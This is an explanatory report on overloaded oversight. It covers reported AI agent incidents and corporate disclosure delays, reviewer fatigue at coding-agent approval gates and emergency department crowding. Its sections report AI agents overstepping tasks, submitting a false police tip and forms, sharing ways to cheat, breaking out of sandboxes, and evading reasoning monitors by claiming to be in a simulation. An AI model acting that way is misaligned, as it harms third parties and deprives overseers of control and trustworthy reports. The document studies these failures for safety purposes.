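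ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 28 September Anthropic found a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, 72 days after Claude had sent it to police. The police system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Claude sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its review, so nearly all of those 72 days fell during the review. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that Anthropic started with its cybersecurity tests and saved lower-risk ones, including this one, for last. This was reasonable triage, but it left the transcript waiting in a queue of unreviewed material, and no monitor had flagged it.

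The larger search that Anthropic described on 9 September evidently hadn't found the tip. It may not have covered this test, or it may have covered the test without flagging the tip, because a scan for signs of internet access is not much use on a test that is supposed to use the internet.

According to press reports that Novaknown cites, Anthropic's agents submitted one visa application through a US State Department form in May and 19 more in August, while the tip was still undiscovered. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none. If Anthropic had reviewed its web-browsing tests in July, it would probably have learned that its instructions allowed agents to submit forms, and it could have changed the instructions before August.

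### A backlog in training

Anthropic's clearest account of an overloaded team concerns its reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a task and the software that scores the model's attempt. A flawed one can reward cheating or be impossible to solve without it. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided what to do about them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

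In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

This closely matches Reid and colleagues' definition of oversight saturation, although Anthropic does not say whether the reviewers made these mistakes because they were rushed. The freeze was large-scale load shedding, and it happened months before anyone knew about the intrusions.

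The backlog may have helped cause the intrusions, even if it didn't delay their discovery. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour in the real incidents came from environments that reviewers had missed.

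### Research finding or incident

OpenAI explains its silence about the wiki by saying it treated the episode as research. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company says it has historically communicated misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow its developers' intentions, through research publications, and that it considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already described there. By contrast, it handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it the day after connecting it to its own agents.

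The label made a large difference. Outsiders made the first public report on the wiki, at least 75 days after the visits from OpenAI's network. Yet the agents behaved in much the same way in both cases: they found a shared place to write, exchanged ways to cheat and looked for ways around their restrictions. A research team would naturally ask what this reveals about the model, and could take months to write up the answer. A security team would also ask whose website it was and whether anyone had told the owner.

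OpenAI has acknowledged the classification, so that part of the explanation is well supported. It is less certain whether OpenAI also held the news back. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't cover its executives.

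Other evidence doesn't depend on anonymous employees. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one member said the company refused to answer. A habit of saving such findings for research papers wouldn't explain that refusal. OpenAI probably did hold the news back for some time after July, although a reluctance to answer questions during an investigation could explain part of the silence.

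Outsiders kept finding what OpenAI had not disclosed. Volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the report on the wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and within days Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites. OpenAI then began to publish more, releasing six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By 16 October the total had reached 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A typical case was therefore several months old when the public heard of it.

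Anthropic's reporting delays were shorter. It notified the victims of the first three intrusions three days after identifying them and published its account three days after that. It waited nine days to tell the police about the false tip, and said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic could have sent the police a short warning on 28 September, when it was sure enough to shut down the test that had produced the false tip. The police didn't need an analysis of the model's reasoning to discard it. Checking before publishing does have some value, though. In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September after concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it blamed the earlier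 mistake partly on its wish to publish quickly.

### Whether routine monitoring would have helped

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

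None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied". The evidence of the cyber-test intrusions was likewise in transcripts that nobody had read.

The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show that monitoring would catch everything. Any incident that an agent successfully hid would be missing. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

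When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own intrusions, the monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious PyPI package, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated its actions as having no real consequences. A company can therefore read every transcript and still miss an incident if its monitor relies on the agent's account of events.

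Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person. A slow human response therefore does less damage, although someone still has to work through the alerts. After the October findings, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its condition for restoring access, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is confirmation that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that the actions it found had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, though, the impact was minimal because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

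### Reporting deadlines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets the deadlines that Nolan cites, which are 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. If the wiki episode counted as serious and OpenAI knew about it on 21 June, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 6 July.

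No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode, according to Nolan. Some states set reporting deadlines, but only for certain incidents. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit from 2027. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would leave out most of the incidents in the table. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, wants the laws widened to cover those incidents.

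Tighter reporting deadlines would not have shortened the longest delays much, because a deadline generally runs from when a company learns of an incident. The police heard about the false tip after 81 days, but 72 of those passed before the company knew about it. For the January intrusion, no deadline would have started until August. Tighter deadlines could also give companies a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents.

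Much less is known about whether the authorities could cope with more reports. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI met the deadline or how quickly the AI Office handles reports. If lawmakers widen the duty to report, these offices will need their own triage staff, since a single company published 19 cases by mid-October, most of which the law did not require it to publish.

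## People approving the actions of coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have security teams and automated monitors to oversee the agents they test, but a developer using a coding agent is often the only person overseeing it, mainly through an approval gate. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or deleting a file, and a rule or a model scores its risk. Low-risk actions run immediately, while risky ones wait for the developer to approve or reject them.

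Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August, in which a second model does most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them later. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision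 goes back to a person.

Users can't always tell who is approving an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in May and June and found a case in which Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". The paper attributes this to a model that sometimes reviews actions in the user's place without telling them.

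### What users do with the prompts

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. A perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of proposed commands if 97% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests they read some of what the agent presents. But a developer can reject a safe plan because it is badly designed, so the comparison doesn't show how many dangerous commands users miss.

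The settings users choose are better evidence. As of June, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let Claude run any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which gives it nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. This is a kind of load shedding in which users give up oversight while the agent keeps working at full speed.

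*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. For example, a prompt to run an installation script shows the script's name but not its code.

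People also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

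That is only partly convincing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and we would expect some rise when users stop approving each step, because they can then object only by interrupting. Few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

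Interrupting also works only if someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch an agent for that long. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

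*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how sending more actions to a person for approval could make an agent less safe. Turan, an independent researcher, wrote a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups, 83 actions, count as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a gate sends every action that scores at or above a chosen threshold to a person.

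The labels are debatable. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, which illustrates how much the right answer depends on one's appetite for risk. All three reviewers were simulated, so the results don't show how much real developers would agree.

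The simulated person behind the gate is fully reliable up to a capacity *C* and then gets worse:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous one. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, but the chance falls to 50% by the 50th action and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

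A dangerous action can get through in two ways. The gate may never escalate it, or the reviewer may approve it. Lowering the threshold makes the first less likely and the second more likely, so the safest setting is somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
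|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At *C* = 25, escalating 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything is escalated. Under the formula, the reviewer's reliability falls to 20% after about 65 actions. A reviewer who has to handle all 125 actions therefore reviews about 60 at that level, but only about 15 when 64% of the actions, or 80, are escalated. Deliberately flooding the reviewer with requests makes the effect worse.

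The result depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, while nobody catches those that the gate lets through without review. Escalating an extra action therefore does harm only by pushing later ones further down the queue. If the reviewer could always take the riskiest actions first, escalating everything would be at least as safe as any other setting. But an agent usually needs an answer about one action before it can propose the next, so a reviewer at an approval gate has little chance to choose the order.

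Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Turan also chose the values for the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor, and says the result follows from them. The formula has no term for rest. It also treats a fresh reviewer as never making a mistake, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic.

### Experiments with people

Anthropic has since run a large experiment that tests part of the assumption. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

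The direction of the change supports Turan's model, but Anthropic's testers began with a catch rate of about 17%, whereas Turan's reviewer begins at 100%. If 17% is what an untired tester manages, roughly 96% of the misses in this experiment would have happened even if nobody had got tired. Most testers had trouble from the first few prompts, so overload explains only a small part of the misses.

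Developers may be more careful than this in their own work. The testers used an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how quickly they clicked. And Anthropic was testing people against its own product.

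People did much better in an experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, payments and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan reports that participants who were asked to approve actions one at a time blocked about 60% of these.

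Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants had practised on examples, and the prompts described everyday actions rather than commands. Unwanted actions were also common, so participants had a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers had to find a single dangerous command in a session of routine ones, which is closer to what developers face. Turan's list, in which two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, is less like developers' work than either experiment.

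Approval habits can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Such reviews happen after the code is finished, so they come later than an approval gate and allow more time. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

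Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents improved during the year. Reviewers would reasonably approve better code more often and comment on it less. Yu and colleagues found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, but for any one reviewer the two rise together and are hard to separate. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This fits the delay formula if reviewers were busier, but they could equally have stopped treating agents' code as urgent.

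Neither source of long-run data supports a sharp threshold like *C*. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for a sudden shift in how often reviewers approved AI-written code and found that a straight line fitted the trend well. The rise in Yu and colleagues' figures is uneven but also gradual. Nobody has yet fitted a curve for tiredness within one sitting, which may behave differently from a habit that builds up over many weeks.

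### Whether oversight wears away skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's action, a person has to understand the task, know what the agent has already done and anticipate what could go wrong. People develop and keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. As agents take over the work, people get less practice and spend more time approving, so the abilities weaken. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a break won't restore them, though it can relieve tiredness.

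The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that operators of automated systems lose the skills they need for the rare occasions when the automation fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that training may create a feedback loop, because developers often train AI models on signals of user approval. If a tired or unskilled overseer approves a plan after a glance, that approval may count as a success in training, and later models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next overseer would then have even less reason to look closely.

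The evidence for the loss of skill is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance, early brain-activity measurements from people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task. Little of it follows the same overseers for months and measures how many bad actions they catch, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

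Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough while agents keep changing. The first reply is stronger, because the data on auto-approval show that developers are adapting, but by checking less.

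If Mitchell and colleagues are right, Turan's *C* shrinks over months as the overseer's skill declines. In Woods's terms, the team would be losing adaptive capacity as well as using up its margin. A manager would probably not notice, because the team would have as many people as before and might even approve actions faster. Hiring would help only if the new people knew how to do the work without an agent, and they may never have had the chance to learn.

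### Checking an agent in a biology laboratory

Overseers with both time and expertise can still be fooled. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The results fell within the allowed range, so the agent appeared to have succeeded.

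When the researchers went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. With a less typical fly, the answer would have been wrong, and in real research there would have been no known correct answer to check it against.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could check this quickly on a graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check can miss errors in timing. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without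 errors and the graph still looks right.

The researchers also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. A short prompt left it to make its own assumptions, some of them wrong. A long prompt spelled out the method, but it took work to write and could give away so much of the solution that the agent's success would mean little. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt and cost more to run with the long one.

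Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee an agent, a person needs to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene in time. In their experience, companies that build agents concentrate on intervention and some control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. But a prompt doesn't help much if the person can't tell what they are approving.

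The fieldwork covered one laboratory, where researchers tested agents after the fact rather than approving their actions live, so it can't show how common such errors are. The researchers also weren't overloaded; they had trouble spotting mistakes because the evidence was in the agent's steps, not in its output. But reading the steps takes time, so mistakes that are hard to see can lead to overload. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Someone who had to check 20 such answers a day would need ten hours to read the logs, but only a few minutes to glance at the results.

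### Filters, fewer prompts and better ones

Many designers of these systems would reply that approval fatigue is a design problem, and that people would pay attention again if approval requests were less frequent, better timed and clearer. Some evidence supports each part of this view, but most of it shows that people can be given less to review, and much less of it shows that they then review the remaining requests better.

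Filtering has the best results. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. That version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check every action.

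Yan's experiment is less favourable to automated review. A model reviewing each action blocked about 54% of the unwanted ones, no better than the people who approved each action themselves. Yan's participants were more attentive than Anthropic's testers. The unwanted actions were also everyday ones, such as reading private messages, and whether these are acceptable depends more on what the user wants. Automated review probably has the clearest advantage where the danger is technical and the person is paying little attention.

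A filter could also help by leaving people with fewer and more important decisions, but Anthropic's figures offer little evidence of this. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the dangerous commands it blocked. However, the testers were reading these commands among many routine ones, and a person who sees two prompts a day might read them more carefully. Anthropic compared people with the classifier but did not test people reviewing commands after it had filtered them.

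Yan tested whether fewer prompts help. One group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for participants who were asked about every action. The group had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead did so because someone approved them when asked. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people, so the test provides little evidence about long sessions, but it does show that people who get fewer prompts don't automatically read them better.

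Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, drawing on older research on vigilance. Breaks would probably help with the decline in catch rate from 17% to 5% that Anthropic saw, but they can't do much about the 83% of commands that testers missed at the start. The timing of prompts may matter too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end. That preference doesn't show that people catch more errors this way, and they can prefer a design that leads them to catch fewer. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, such as having to record their own judgement before they see the system's.

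Even an alert user can't make a good decision from an uninformative prompt, which was the problem in the 31 reports of such prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A clearer prompt would list the files a command would delete and show whether the user could get them back. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, also want prompts to show whether an action is reversible. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry. A "don't ask again" button does this by turning a few careless approvals into a permanent rule.

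Programmers interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that visible failures prompted them to start actively evaluating an agent's work again. Until then, they often relied on whether the program seemed to run. People are therefore least likely to catch silent failures, where the program still seems to run.

A company can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on these studies. Mitchell and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues would give a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake threats onto X-rays of real luggage. Records of who missed errors could end up in performance reviews, which would give reviewers a reason to look for the planted errors and ignore real ones.

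## Emergency departments that run out of beds and staff

A developer who is tired of permission prompts can clear the queue by approving them all, but patients waiting in a hospital emergency department remain visible in the corridor, so researchers can watch how staff respond. Resilience engineering drew much of its evidence from these departments. They can't turn away most of the people who arrive, and they often can't move out the people they have finished treating. Many of their patients are boarders, who have been admitted to the hospital but stay in the emergency department because no ward has a bed for them.

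### How a department stretches

*Minding the Gaps* (Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, 2008) describes four ways of working in one large emergency department. On an ordinary day, staff absorbed small changes without seeming to do anything special. As demand rose, an experienced person noticed things slipping and looked for extra room, for example by moving admitted patients who were waiting for a ward bed into the hallway. If that wasn't enough, the whole department changed how it worked and, in the extreme, treated only life-threatening illness. The fourth way of working was the disaster plan, which reorganises everything.

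Hospitals are reluctant to use the disaster plan without an obvious outside trigger, such as a bus crash. The same number of patients arriving one at a time over an evening may not count as a trigger, even if they need just as much care.

Every way of stretching capacity creates problems, often later or for someone else. Corridor beds add space but not nurses or equipment. In *Something has to be done*, published by the American College of Emergency Physicians, a doctor describes a busy suburban department where 12 or more patients often lie in hallway beds, typically with no monitor or assigned nurse. One of them went into cardiac arrest after 12.5 hours in the department, and the doctor learned of it from a technician who thought the patient "didn't look good".

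A department can keep up its normal output for a while by borrowing clinicians from other duties. In a longer surge, managers extend shifts or call back people who have just been on call. Nemeth and colleagues estimate that staff then need days to return to normal, so the department would have less spare capacity if a second surge came during that time.

Staff also shorten their assessments. Snoey and Morocco (2025), in *The emergency in emergency medicine*, describe colleagues who size patients up by eye and "shotgun" their orders, and call these conditions the new normal. Care starts sooner this way, but a doctor who orders tests before a proper examination will probably order some the patient doesn't need, which staff must still run and read. A department can also ask ambulances to go elsewhere, which shifts some of its load to neighbouring departments.

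### An evening of free fall

Nemeth and colleagues describe an evening when this stretching failed in two adjoining units of the department, a trauma unit with five beds and an acute care unit with 21. When the evening shift began at 15:00, the department had 43 boarders. Twenty-eight filled a separate unit reserved for them, and the other 15 were spread across the acute care areas and the hallway. Admitted patients on ventilators occupied all four of the acute unit's critical care bays, so its best-equipped spaces were full before the shift's first emergency.

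That emergency arrived by ambulance during the handover rounds. Over the next four hours, five more critically ill patients came in needing ventilators and other intensive treatment. Several other people came in with serious but less critical problems, such as chest pain that suggested a heart attack. Staff filled every treatment space and then every spot that could hold a stretcher. When they ran out of stretchers, they put new patients in chairs near the nursing station.

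By then it was hard to move through the treatment area. Each new critical patient needed a space with particular equipment, so staff had to move whoever was in it at very short notice. Staff could treat only life-threatening illness. They later called the situation "free fall" because they no longer knew how many patients were in the unit or what was wrong with them.

After running out of bays, floor space and stretchers, staff finally lost track of their patients. This was probably the most dangerous loss, because triage means treating the sickest patients first, and staff cannot do that without knowing who is in the room. The earlier shortages probably contributed, since patients are harder to track when staff keep moving them.

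The staff felt in control again at about 22:00. They knew which patients were present, where they were, and at least roughly what was wrong with each. Nemeth and colleagues emphasise that the staff invented new strategies as they went and made "sacrifice decisions", giving up lesser goals to protect more important ones. But the last of the six critical patients had arrived by about 19:00, so a lull in critical arrivals may also have helped.

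No adverse events are known to have resulted. This is weak evidence that the patients were safe, because staff who don't know who is in their unit can't easily notice harm.

### Going solid

The free-fall department was full of boarders because the rest of the hospital couldn't take them. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) explains what happens when every unit in a hospital is full. The title is nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water. A boiler normally also holds steam, which compresses and so cushions changes in pressure. Without the steam, the boiler's behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control.

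Spare beds provide a similar cushion. If the intensive care unit (ICU) is full, the recovery room can keep a patient for a few more hours with little effect on the rest of the hospital. Once the recovery room and the wards are full too, the hospital becomes tightly coupled, meaning a small delay in one unit immediately affects the others.

In one large US hospital, a routine operation on patient A was nearly over, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room, waiting for an ICU bed. Patient C was well enough to leave the ICU but had no ward bed to go to. Patient D was ready to go home from the ward but was waiting for a relative to provide a ride. The relative's delay therefore kept patient A in the operating room.

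If each of the three moves ahead of A's had an independent 90% chance of happening on time, A would leave on time in only 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases, even though every unit was performing fairly well. In the delay formula, a full ward lowers μ for the recovery room, because a recovery bed can't serve anyone new until its occupant leaves.

The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each operation's expected finishing time with another patient's expected discharge, and senior managers helped decide who got individual beds. This kept surgery going, but it relied on beds that were not yet free. Cook and Rasmussen describe another case in which staff routinely started operations before an ICU bed was free. A patient who was due to leave the ICU got worse and had to stay, so the team cancelled an operation when the surgical patient was already under anaesthetic.

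The chain can also extend outside the hospital. In *Access Block and Accountability Failure*, the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians traces it from people who occupy hospital beds while waiting for long-term care to ambulance crews who can't hand over their patients and so can't answer the next call.

Cook and Rasmussen's evidence is a handful of cases, and they acknowledge that nobody has good measures of when a hospital goes solid. The cases establish the mechanism, since each link in the chain from A to D is a plain physical constraint, but they don't show how often it happens or how many patients it harms.

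### Units that protect their own margin

A unit in a crowded hospital can also reduce its own load by adding to another unit's. Stephens, Woods and colleagues call this a defensive strategy in *Colliding Dilemmas* (2011). In one hospital, the ICU delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory studies or intensive treatments. The ICU may have been responding to a rule requiring one nurse for every patient. The emergency department was responsible for these patients, but the ICU decided when to take them, so it could protect its staffing ratio while emergency staff did the extra work. Critically ill patients do worse when this transfer is late.

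Cook and Rasmussen describe staff in some units who reserve beds for later surgical patients by claiming that a free bed is still being cleaned, or by keeping a patient in the ICU who is well enough to leave. Staff may also overstate how sick their patients are to get more nurses. Each of these tactics makes sense for the unit that uses it, but together they prolong the shortage that prompted them.

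Stephens and colleagues argue that defensive strategies at best leave the hospital's total margin unchanged, but one of their own examples fits this less clearly. An emergency department whose patients the wards wouldn't accept began moving them into the ward corridors without asking. A study of this practice found that patients' outcomes were no worse. It may even have helped, since a few extra patients on each of several wards are easier to look after than dozens in one department, and ward staff can free beds. Stephens and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which a defensive move improved the overall outcome.

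Other departments reorganised the space and staff they already had. One set up a separate area where a single nurse could watch up to six psychiatric patients, who often waited a long time for admission because budget cuts had left the psychiatric wards short of resources. The same department relaxed its standards for discharging mental health patients at weekends, when insurance rules made admission difficult. This made room but meant accepting more risk for the patients it sent home.

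In the most promising arrangement, an emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to boarders, and the inpatient services agreed to provide the nurses. This let emergency staff return to new arrivals and gave the wards somewhere to put patients they had no beds for. But a shared reserve can still fill up. The free-fall department also kept one of its five units for boarders, and that unit was full by 15:00.

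Hoarding looks more like working at cross-purposes than like saturation. More beds would reduce the incentive to hoard, but staff would still have a reason to hoard if the hospital judged each unit only on its own performance.

### Recognising that a unit is nearly full

Miller and Xiao (2007), in *Multi-level strategies to achieve resilience for an organisation operating at capacity*, studied a surgical unit in a dedicated trauma hospital, where periods of very high demand are normal. They interviewed six people who had different roles in allocating the unit's resources. Emergency admissions rose and fell in short cycles within longer ones, and these patterns were the main influence on decisions at three levels of management. Staff planned buffers at several levels of the organisation instead of depending on one reserve. Six people's accounts can't show how well these buffers worked.

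Staff can prepare for the usual pattern, but they also need to recognise when a particular day is going wrong. Some ICUs have a "bedmeister", who tracks which patients could move to a less intensive unit at short notice. The number of such patients is close to a direct count of the ICU's margin. Moerman and colleagues found that nobody had tracked margin in the V250 train project. An ICU with no patients left to move has lost one of its main options, even if everyone in it is still receiving excellent care.

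The free-fall department had similar warning signs at 15:00, with 43 boarders and no free critical care bay. Waiting times for new patients would have given a later warning. The people who had to recognise the trend and reorganise the department were also treating its patients, so they had the least time to look for warning signs when they most needed to see them.

Nemeth and colleagues also recommend watching for workarounds, because staff invent them where the normal arrangements are failing. But a workaround is a useful warning only while it is unusual. The free-fall department had first put patients in the hallway several years earlier, in response to exceptional pressure. By the evening of the crisis, this was routine and no longer alarmed anyone.

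### Waiting times and deaths

The largest recent study of the effects of long waits on patients is the Office for National Statistics (ONS) paper *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025). It used linked health records for 6.7 million people, according to The Independent. They had attended an accident and emergency (A&E) department between 21 March 2021 and 30 April 2022, had not needed immediate care, and had left alive, to go home or to a ward. Within 30 days, 1.3% of them had died.

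ONS adjusted for age, other social and demographic factors, and clinical differences between patients. The risk of death began to rise after about two hours in A&E. HSJ (2025), a health service journal, reports the ratios in the table. The last column applies these ratios to ONS's estimate for an 80-year-old who spent two hours in A&E. It is only a rough guide because the ratios may differ with age.

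| Total time in A&E | Risk of death compared with two hours | Approximate 30-day risk at age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.1 | 0.9% |
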